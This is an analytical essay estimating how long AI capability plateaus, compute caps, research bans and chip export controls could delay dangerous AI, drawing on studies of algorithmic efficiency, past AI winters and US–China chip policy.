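Growth in any real process levels off eventually. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the standard equation for growth that does so. If *A* is capability, *K* is the ceiling and *k* is the initial growth rate, capability grows at a proportional rate of

*k*(1 − *A*/*K*).

A ceiling on capability slows growth by only 0.1% when capability is a thousandth of the ceiling, and by 10% when it is a tenth. Fast progress today is therefore compatible with a ceiling at ten times current capability or a million times, and people would notice the ceiling only when capability was fairly close to it.

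*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues for a low ceiling on AI capability, on the grounds that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in the real world, where reliable information is limited. For example, no system could predict exactly who will commit a crime and when, since nobody has data on the passing feelings and circumstances that lead to it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom the paper cites, argue that this kind of uncertainty may prevent even very capable AI from doing much better than human experts on many practical tasks.

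This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could foresee everything, but a weaker reason to expect AI to stay harmless, because many dangerous tasks involve much less uncertainty. For example, an AI system looking for a way into a computer network can test its guesses and learn from the failures. The Riemann proof also shows that AI can help find things that were not in the human writing it learned from.

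Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if you count groups of AI systems working together. Developers can copy a system along with everything it has learned, run it faster on better hardware, and share what one copy learns with the rest. Even if no single system ever became smarter than a gifted person, a company could run a million copies at several times human speed.

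A comment on the forum post *why do people think humans are stupid* points out that our slightly less intelligent ancestors lived for millions of years without developing a civilisation. Humans may therefore have little more than the minimum intelligence that civilisation requires. It would then be a strange coincidence if the maximum possible intelligence were just above ours, though the argument doesn't show how much higher the maximum is.

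AI capability certainly has some limits. Signals can't travel faster than light, computing takes energy, experiments on living things take time, and no algorithm can solve certain logical problems. But none of these limits is known to lie near the human level, so a ceiling low enough to serve as a safeguard seems unlikely.

### How long did earlier stalls last?

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it collapse. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes the one that began in the late 1980s. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. The computer maker DEC said two of its systems saved it more than $40 million a year. But the rules needed constant upkeep, and by 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems. Few other companies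 could afford that, and the market collapsed.

Many accounts also include an AI winter from 1974 to 1980, after a critical British government report. Haigh disputes this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. Membership of a leading group for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, supposedly the worst years.

Neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems, had their own slumps. A 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little a network with a single layer of adjustable connections could do. According to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, interest revived after a 1986 paper showed how to train networks with several layers, then faded again until the 2010s.

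| Slump | Approximate length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| AI funding, 1974–1980 (disputed) | 6 years | Expert systems, then government money prompted by fear of Japanese competition |
| Neural networks, 1969–1986 | 17 years | A practical way to train several layers |
| AI generally, late 1980s to early 2010s | 20 years or more | The success of neural networks |
| Neural networks, 1990s to 2012 | 15 to 20 years | Large collections of labelled images and faster chips |

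The last two rows largely describe the same slump, which leaves at most three cases. If they lasted 6, 17 and 20 years, stalls ended at a rate of about 7% a year (three endings in 43 years). At that rate, half of all stalls would end within ten years. But with only three cases, the 95% range for the yearly rate is about 1.4% to 17%, so the median stall could last anywhere from 4 to 48 years. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the slumps overlap and the list leaves out any approach that never recovered.

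These winters were also slumps in funding and enthusiasm, and capability can keep improving during such slumps. During the long winter, IBM's statistical methods transformed speech recognition, and by 1996 neural networks were reading handwritten digits on bank cheques. Investors could mistake a future winter for a plateau while AI continued to improve.

Experts can also mistake a temporary obstacle for a permanent one. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences because nobody had made them work. Writing in Communications of the ACM, a computer-vision researcher admits to having been a sceptic until the breakthrough of 2012. The researcher gives much of the credit for it to photographs that people had uploaded to the internet and graphics chips first developed for video games, neither of which was produced to end a stall in AI.

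A stall today might be shorter than those in the table, because far more people and money would go into ending it and AI could help. But researchers may already have found the easier ideas. If we cautiously assume only a 2% chance each year of a breakthrough that ends the stall, half of all stalls would end within about 34 years, and nearly a fifth within ten. A stall that began at the end of 2026 would have about a 22% chance of lasting to the end of 2100.

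### What would slower growth in computing power do?

AI companies could once rent all the chips they needed within days. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between planning and use. Investors who want to see results before paying for the next expansion must therefore wait longer each time.

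In 2025 OpenAI had an estimated $15 billion worth of computing power, which was growing 2.2-fold each year. At that pace it would have a trillion dollars' worth by around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this to around 2035. The delay could be smaller if companies build faster. The AI company xAI built one of the largest data centres in 122 days.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a compute slowdown would delay AI progress. It measures progress by the time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

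In their model, the time horizon depends on the computing power used for training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power. Since computing power and the time horizon both grew at steady rates over those years, the model implies that

growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of computing power,

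where *c* is a constant. If computing power grew half as fast, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Progress from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working month would then take about five years instead of two and a half.

Whitfill and colleagues combined this rule with OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. They found that AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend suggests. An 80% success rate on those tasks would come seven years later than the trend suggests. The delays are longest for the hardest tasks, because more of the progress they require falls in the slow years. In a version where extra computing power brings diminishing returns, the delay even for week-long tasks is seven years instead of two.

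The evidence for the rule is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use much the same algorithms, and their time horizon rose with computing power roughly as the rule requires, with some levelling off at the top. A bigger weakness is the assumption that progress in algorithms depends only on computing power for experiments. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, but AI researchers might make a large difference if they could improve their own algorithms without more chips. Ord expects the resulting acceleration to end once developers can't make each round of improvement any quicker. But by then AI could be far more capable than when the acceleration began.

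AI would probably keep improving even if spending stopped growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar rises 1.5-fold a year and that spending has been rising 2.5-fold a year. If spending were flat, computing power would still grow 1.5-fold a year, and the time horizon would double roughly every two years under Whitfill and colleagues' rule. Slower growth in inputs could therefore give safety work several more years, but it would not keep AI below a dangerous level for long.

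### What continues during a plateau

A plateau in the best systems would not stop existing ones from spreading. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the cost of running a given AI task by a factor of at least four each year, without any breakthrough in the best systems. At that rate, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Costs would fall more slowly if a shortage of chips caused the plateau, but people would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

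If AI stalled at a level where it could help someone kill on a large scale, the yearly risk from misuse could still rise throughout the plateau as AI got cheaper and more people gained access. Suppose each person or group with access has a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then 0.1% a year with 100 such groups and almost 10% with 10,000. Defenders would have cheaper AI too, which might lower the risk from each group.

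A plateau also wouldn't ensure that anyone used the time to make AI safer. Governments that agree to a pause can fund safety research and set conditions for lifting the pause, but a plateau involves no such agreement. AI companies would have strong reasons to end the plateau as soon as possible, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that researchers may pursue new methods more intensely if the current approach reaches its limit.

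Safety research might shrink during a plateau. Haigh describes how, in the long AI winter, grants became harder to get and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until around 1999. Funders might lose interest in alignment if dangerous AI no longer seemed close. Suppose the plateau has a 2% chance of ending each year, and safety work has a 10% chance each year of producing a secure state. Safety work would then succeed before the plateau ends about 83% of the time. If neglect cut its yearly chance of success to 1%, that figure would fall to about a third.

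A plateau could also end with little warning. After the 2012 breakthrough, researchers took only a year or two to show that neural networks worked well on other vision problems too. A company that found a better method after a long stall could keep it secret and immediately run it on all the chips that had accumulated in the meantime.

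## How fast do better algorithms weaken a limit on computing power?

Nobody can count on a natural plateau, but governments could try to impose one by limiting the computing power, or compute, that anyone may use to train an AI model. Models could still improve under a cap on the number of operations in a training run, because developers keep learning to get more out of each operation. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did five years earlier, but it does much better on a broad test of academic knowledge.

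Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute developers need to reach a given level of capability. It improves with better training data as well as better algorithms. If efficiency triples every year, a training run capped at 10^24 FLOP three years from now will achieve as much as a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP does today.

### The catch-up clock

Suppose the compute needed for some capability halves every *H* months. After *t* months, developers need only 2^(−*t*/*H*) of the original amount. Somebody who has 1/*R* of the original amount can therefore match the capability after

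*t* = *H* × log₂ *R*.

The best-known estimate of *H* comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

Carlsmith rounds this halving time to 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months, and asks how long a rogue project would take to catch up if the leading developer paused. With a tenth of the leader's compute, the project would need about 2.2 years (8 months × 3.32 halvings ≈ 27 months). With a hundredth, it would need about 4.4 years. These figures fall to 1.4 and 2.8 years if the halving time is 5 months, and rise to 3.9 and 7.8 years if it is 14 months.

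Tightening a cap gains relatively little time, because the cap's duration grows only logarithmically with its strictness. Suppose dangerous AI would take 1,000 times the permitted compute with today's algorithms. If that requirement halves every 8 months, the cap would hold for 6.6 years. Making the cap ten times stricter would add only 2.2 years, whereas halving the speed of algorithmic progress would add 6.6. A cap meant to last for decades therefore depends mainly on slowing research on algorithms.

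### How fast is efficiency improving now?

The 8-month figure leaves out every model since 2023. It also covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. Progress is faster in most estimates that use newer models.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how quickly the least compute any model had used to reach each level of capability fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year, a halving time of 2.9 months. A weighted average across levels was about 60-fold a year, a halving time of two months. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

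Ho, now writing for Epoch AI, guesses that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year once all stages of training are included, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. The catch-up formula gives the following times for these rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the rate | Catch-up time with 10% of the compute | With 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Epoch AI, low end | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
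| 2.8× | Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 1 year | 2 years |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 13 months |

All of these rates are uncertain. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so some of the trends are based on only a few models. Ho notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which would imply an absurd improvement of more than 200 million-fold a year. The older estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower once this is corrected.

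Some recent sources still give lower figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a figure of about 3-fold, but for the efficiency of running models rather than training them, so it only weakly supports the older training estimate.

Matching an existing model's capabilities is also easier than reaching them first. In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took only 3% as much compute to train. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model, so distillation appears in the data as a large gain in efficiency.

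A rogue project could use distillation to approach the best existing model, so the fastest rates in the table are most relevant to a project catching up with a leader who has paused. If governments stopped development before anyone had built dangerous AI, a project that caught up with the best existing model would have no stronger model to copy, and would probably progress more slowly from there.

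### Would efficiency keep improving without more compute?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to hope that a limit on computing power would itself slow algorithmic progress. They trained small language models with and without improvements introduced between 2012 and 2023. Together, the improvements they tested raised training efficiency by a factor of less than 10. Adding published estimates for others brought the total to a factor of less than 100. Ho and colleagues had estimated a factor of 22,000 for the same period.

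Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that raise efficiency more at larger scales. The biggest is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, it was about 8 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gave a factor of about 350. Developers also learned to balance model size better against the amount of training data, which raised efficiency by another factor of 3.7 at that scale.

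With these included, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. For tiny training runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, someone with a tenth of the necessary compute would need more than eight years to catch up.

But no serious proposal would set a cap anywhere near 10^16 FLOP. Developers working under a cap of 10^24 FLOP would keep all the gains that already exist at that scale and lose only the further gains that come from larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute may therefore slow algorithmic progress substantially, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Their largest transformer in these comparisons had only 29 million adjustable numbers, and Ho points out that they extrapolated their results across about five orders of magnitude. The researchers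 also left out post-training, the training a model gets after pretraining.

Better data may matter more than either the old or the new estimates suggest. Patel and Han compared the improvement in model designs since GPT-2 with the improvement in publicly available training text between 2019 and 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, written for Dwarkesh Podcast. On the simplest reading, most of the progress in pretraining came from better data, though they call that reading naive. Ho notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than gains that depend on scale do. If he is right, progress under a cap could stay fairly fast.

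### What would MIRI's draft agreement allow?

The draft by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed limits. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and may use only methods on an approved list. Because people already have copies of many powerful models, the draft also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP on models that existed before the agreement.

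The draft also requires anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips to keep it at a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision that the draft uses as its standard. In practice, training uses only part of that capacity. At 40% use, 16 chips running for a year (about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds) would perform

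16 × 989 × 10^12 × 3.15 × 10^7 × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is a fifth of the banned amount, so an unmonitored group of chips this size would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP and six months to reach the lower limit on post-training. Scher and colleagues assume a faster, less precise number format and 50% use, so they estimate two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and a week to reach 10^22 FLOP.

The chip limit is meant to make a forbidden training run impractically slow, but better algorithms undo this quite quickly. If algorithmic efficiency improved 3-fold a year, then after about 18 months, training on 16 chips for a year would achieve as much as a run of 10^24 FLOP does today. At 10-fold a year, that point would come after about eight months.

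MIRI chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP although nobody knows how much compute superintelligence needs. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the sensible thing is to brake. The limit is about a quarter of the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese model released in early 2025, and a training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI calls the choice a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence within the limit using the algorithms and data available when the agreement began. One reader thought that 10^20 FLOP might be enough, in which case the limit would be hopeless, because sixteen H100s could do that much computation in under five hours.

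Each year of negotiation makes the limits riskier, because Scher and colleagues based them on the AI of mid-2025. By December 2026, about 16 months later, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as a run roughly 4 times larger did in mid-2025 if the computing power needed for a given result halves every 8 months, and about 20 times larger if efficiency improves 10-fold a year. Scher and colleagues expected some gain of this kind and set the limit low partly for that reason, but an agreement that took several more years would need new numbers.

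### How much research could a cap prevent?

Because experiments need compute, a cap might also slow the discovery of better algorithms. Barnett (2025) tried to measure this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. He then counted how many of the experiments would have fitted under various caps.

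Even a strict cap on computing power would have allowed about half of the 36 innovations, whether it limited researchers to the compute used to train the 2019 model GPT-2 or to eight H100s, half of what the draft agreement permits outside monitored sites. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation in total because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing such methods can take many chips at once.

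All the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in under two hours. Half of the innovations also may not account for half of the progress. If a few breakthroughs produce most of the gains, as Gundlach and colleagues found, how fast better algorithms weaken a limit depends heavily on whether the next breakthrough takes little compute to discover.

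Barnett's method probably understates the compute that researchers used. He counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and much of the later work needed to show that an idea still helps in large models. That later work may be essential, because an improvement that depends on scale can look unimpressive in a small test. He also had no data on the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he left out post-training. On the other hand, the researchers he studied had plenty of compute. Under a cap, they would use less and look for ideas that needed less compute to test.

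The compute used to develop new innovations is growing, which may make future caps more effective. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the amount used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the median innovation would take about 10^24 FLOP. But some of this growth may reflect how much compute researchers could get rather than how much they needed, so I would not expect a cap to stop as large a share of discoveries as this trend suggests.

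### Banning the research itself

If caps alone won't stop the search for better algorithms, governments could restrict the search directly. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks they would probably have to do so to restrain AI for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues' draft forbids research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It also bans research on better AI chips and on ways of training one model across many small sites. The ban includes methods for selecting and generating training data, which matters if much of the recent progress comes from data. Work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis could continue.

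Scher and colleagues think inspectors could check compliance because few people can do this work. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government could enforce such a ban at home, since most people obey laws that the state takes seriously. His doubts mainly concern rival countries, because research on algorithms doesn't need anything as conspicuous as a large data centre. He also fears that the surveillance needed to be highly confident of compliance would itself be frightening. Barnett adds that governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into classified research programmes, even programmes that comply with the ban.

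Even an imperfect ban could be very useful. If it reduced the yearly gain in efficiency from 10-fold to 2-fold, a project with a tenth of the necessary compute would need 3.3 years to catch up instead of one. Progress would probably slow even without a ban if companies stopped hiring and stopped running large experiments. Past gains came while the field was expanding, and the number of research and engineering staff across the sector still grows by about 23% a year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

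The remaining progress might be uneven, though. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare design changes. Scher and colleagues count the transformer alone as about two years of average progress. A ban could appear to work well for years and then lose much of its margin to one discovery.

### What could speed the clock up?

AI systems that do research are the most serious threat to these estimates. A ban that relies on interviewing human researchers would work much less well if a small group could have AI do the research. AI already seems to be speeding up software work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% in the second quarter of 2026. Writing code faster removes one of the delays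 in finding better algorithms, though it is not the same as finding them.

It is unclear how far this could go without more chips. Ho leans towards thinking that a shortage of compute would hold automated researchers back, but he still sees about a 15% chance of a five-order-of-magnitude improvement in a single year. Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers could be limited by how well they can divide up work and combine the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a lack of data would slow the acceleration without stopping it. These arguments all concern an open-ended race to improve AI. A cap could fail after a much smaller acceleration, since doubling the speed of progress would halve every time in the table above.

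Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work for longer on each problem. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from 10 times more training compute. A limit on training compute doesn't count this extra computation. Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor the use of models as well if running them for longer could make them dangerous, although this might require so much compute that it could happen only at large sites that inspectors already watch.

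### Lowering the cap over time

Carlsmith suggests designing the restrictions to become stricter as algorithms improve. To keep the permitted level of capability constant, regulators would have to lower the cap as fast as efficiency rose. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP would take 4.2 years to reach 10^22 FLOP if it fell 3-fold a year, or two years if it fell 10-fold a year. Monitoring begins at 10^22 FLOP in the draft agreement.

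The permitted number of unmonitored chips would have to fall too. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to shrink to a single chip in about two and a half years. At 10-fold a year, it would have to do so in just over one year. If a research ban held progress to 1.3-fold a year, the same reduction would take more than ten years.

A lower limit is harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but that finding groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They already expect the limit of 16 chips to be hard to enforce, though they allow for lowering it to eight.

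Regulators would also have to act in time. Under the draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree. If efficiency was improving 10-fold a year and they argued for a year, the limits would end up ten times too loose. Monitored training runs would give regulators some evidence of how fast algorithms were improving, but wouldn't reveal progress kept secret.

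Lowering the cap after someone has trained a dangerous model would be too late. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments would have to control the use of small groups of chips everywhere, and they could never be sure that every copy of the model was gone. They also couldn't make people forget a better algorithm, so he considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

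Even if regulators lower a cap on time, it eventually falls low enough to cover ordinary computers. If someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip, for example, Barnett thinks limiting compute would probably no longer be feasible. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

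## How long can control of chips and chip factories hold?

Governments can cap computing power only if they know where the AI chips are, and tracking the chips is practical only because so few companies can make them. China is trying hard to build its own alternatives to those companies, so its progress is the best evidence of how long chipmaking will stay this concentrated. American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip control, but they are meant to slow China down while leaving American companies free to build what they like. To guard against every route to catastrophe, chip controls would also have to restrain the countries that impose them.

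### Four narrow points

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the logic die busy. One company designs the chip, another prints its transistors onto silicon using lithography machines, and a third makes the memory.

Lithography is the hardest step to replace. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of machines that use it. Export controls keep these machines out of China, and Epoch AI expects China's own advanced machines to arrive only after 2030. Until then SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has to print each fine layer in several passes on older machines, which is slower and more expensive.

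The leading factories belong to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes Nvidia's best chips. The process for Nvidia's newest generation fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the best mass-production process at China's SMIC fits 113 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last through 2030, because TSMC will keep improving too. To replace TSMC, China would need better machines and years of practice at producing chips without defects. It could partly compensate by stacking layers of logic, but Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, doesn't plan to do that in its AI chips until 2030.

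SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American restrictions began in December 2024. That was enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese memory makers can supply HBM for about 240,000 Ascend chips this year. That estimate may be too high, since *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume.

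Chip design is the easiest step to replace. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. But Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba and others already design their own AI chips. Their larger problem is software. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia's.

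### Rivals build their own

Analysts compare chips in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. These are Epoch AI's median estimates of yearly output.

| Year | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, with memory from all sources | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 2028, with Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million |
| 2030, if Chinese HBM grows very fast | 12–18 million | No estimate |

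Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's today and could fall to about 1%. But whether a safeguard works depends on how much computing power dangerous AI needs, regardless of Nvidia's lead. At 40% utilization, 880,000 H100s could perform about 10^28 FLOP in a year, roughly 10,000 times the limit on a single training run in MIRI's draft agreement. So export controls can keep China behind the United States for years and still leave it with a dangerous amount of computing power.

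Some forecasts expect China to become independent sooner. *Escape Velocity*, a report by the technology analysis firm Futurum, forecasts that China will stop depending on foreign suppliers for AI processors in 2027 or 2028 and for advanced high-bandwidth memory in 2028. It cites Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips, which grew almost 14-fold between late 2023 and late 2025. This growth is weak evidence of independence, because a teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found logic from TSMC and memory from South Korea. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei has brought its next Ascend chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027. We can't infer from an earlier launch how many chips Huawei will be able to make.

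### Chips leak across borders

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The analysts used two methods. Adding up reported diversions from legal supply chains and adjusting for undetected cases gave about 530,000. Multiplying the number of black-market dealers in China by their likely sales gave about 700,000.

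It is reassuring that the two estimates agree, but both rest on guesses about how many diversions go undetected. The analysts allowed for a detection rate anywhere from 10% to 80%. Customs records suggest that the problem is real and large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

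The smuggling estimate also leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Renting was generally legal until November 2026, so a company could train a model on banned chips in Malaysia without moving them to China.

MIRI's draft would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and the smuggled chips would be enough for about 41,000 groups of that size. But the smuggling took place between rival countries, and selling the banned chips inside China isn't illegal. If China joined an agreement, police could pursue sellers both there and in the countries the chips came from.

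### The holder relaxes the rules

The United States began restricting sales to Huawei and sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2019. In October 2022 it also banned exports of advanced AI chips to China. Here is what has happened to the main rules since.

| Rule | What happened next | How long it stood unrelaxed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: limits on chip performance | Stricter limits replaced it in October 2023 | 12 months |
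| October 2023: stricter limits | The government announced an exception for Nvidia's H200 in December 2025 | 26 months |
| December 2024: limits on HBM | Still in force | 24 months so far |
| January 2025: licences for chip sales to most of the world | The new administration declined to enforce it in early 2025 and repealed it in November 2026 | A few months at most |
| April 2025: licences for Nvidia's H20 | The government lifted the restriction in July 2025 | 3 months |
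| November 2026: limits on overseas data centres | In force | Under 3 weeks so far |

The government tightened the original limits in 2023 after Nvidia designed chips that fell just below them. The Biden administration wrote the January 2025 rule partly to stop chips from reaching China through other countries, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains. Nvidia strongly opposed the rule. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the government took so long to replace it that billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

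The United States lifted the H20 restriction for diplomatic reasons. China had cut off rare earth minerals and magnets, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Nvidia had to resume sales to restart those shipments, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Allowing H200 sales is a much bigger concession. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip the United States has ever approved for sale to China.

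Loosening export controls doesn't always get more chips into China. When the US allowed sales of the H20 chip to China again, Chinese regulators responded by banning purchases of it. In September 2026, Stan reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that licensed chips still weren't reaching China.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls. Days after Huang resigned, the government issued its latest restrictions, a 132-page rule described in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and gives companies with existing deals 90 days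 to get them. It also restricts overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies.

Commerce normally runs export controls, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule. Trump said the disagreement was between officials who want to be friendly with China and others who want a "blowup", and that both views were acceptable. Rules that depend on which group is winning could change again quickly. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that China has extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony but can still retaliate.

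The five older rules were in force for a combined total of almost six years, counting each until it was relaxed or replaced, or until today if it still stands. The government relaxed three of them, or about one for every two years that a rule was in force. At that rate, half of all such rules would be relaxed within about 16 months. The rate is uncertain because it rests on only three relaxations, and its 95% range is about 0.1 to 1.5 relaxations per rule per year. The core of the policy, the ban on selling China the very best chips, has lasted longer, surviving for four years under two presidents.

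### Ordinary hardware catches up

Control also weakens as computing gets cheaper. Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 and performs 0.34 trillion low-precision operations a second per dollar. Huawei's newest chip performs about 0.10 trillion per dollar if it costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar improves 1.5-fold each year. At that rate, the computing power of 16 H100s, which cost $500,000 in 2025, would cost $2,000, the price of a good home computer, after about 14 years. If better algorithms also cut the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, $2,000 would be enough in less than four years.

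Cheap chips still come from the same few factories, so governments could in principle limit sales of them too. But people could still use the gaming computers they already had.

### Breakout time and the chips already sold

Nobody has good estimates of breakout times. Barnett and Scher list as an open research question how long various countries would take to make their own chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of AI. For a training run that needs *C* operations on *N* chips, each performing *r* operations a second, breakout time is roughly

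preparation time + *C* / (*N* × *r*).

If dangerous AI takes 10^27 FLOP and an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, a state with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years of computing. A state with 100,000 would need about ten months, and one with a million about a month. A state with no chips or suppliers would first have to build a factory, which takes four to five years even for companies that know how to build one and can buy the machines.

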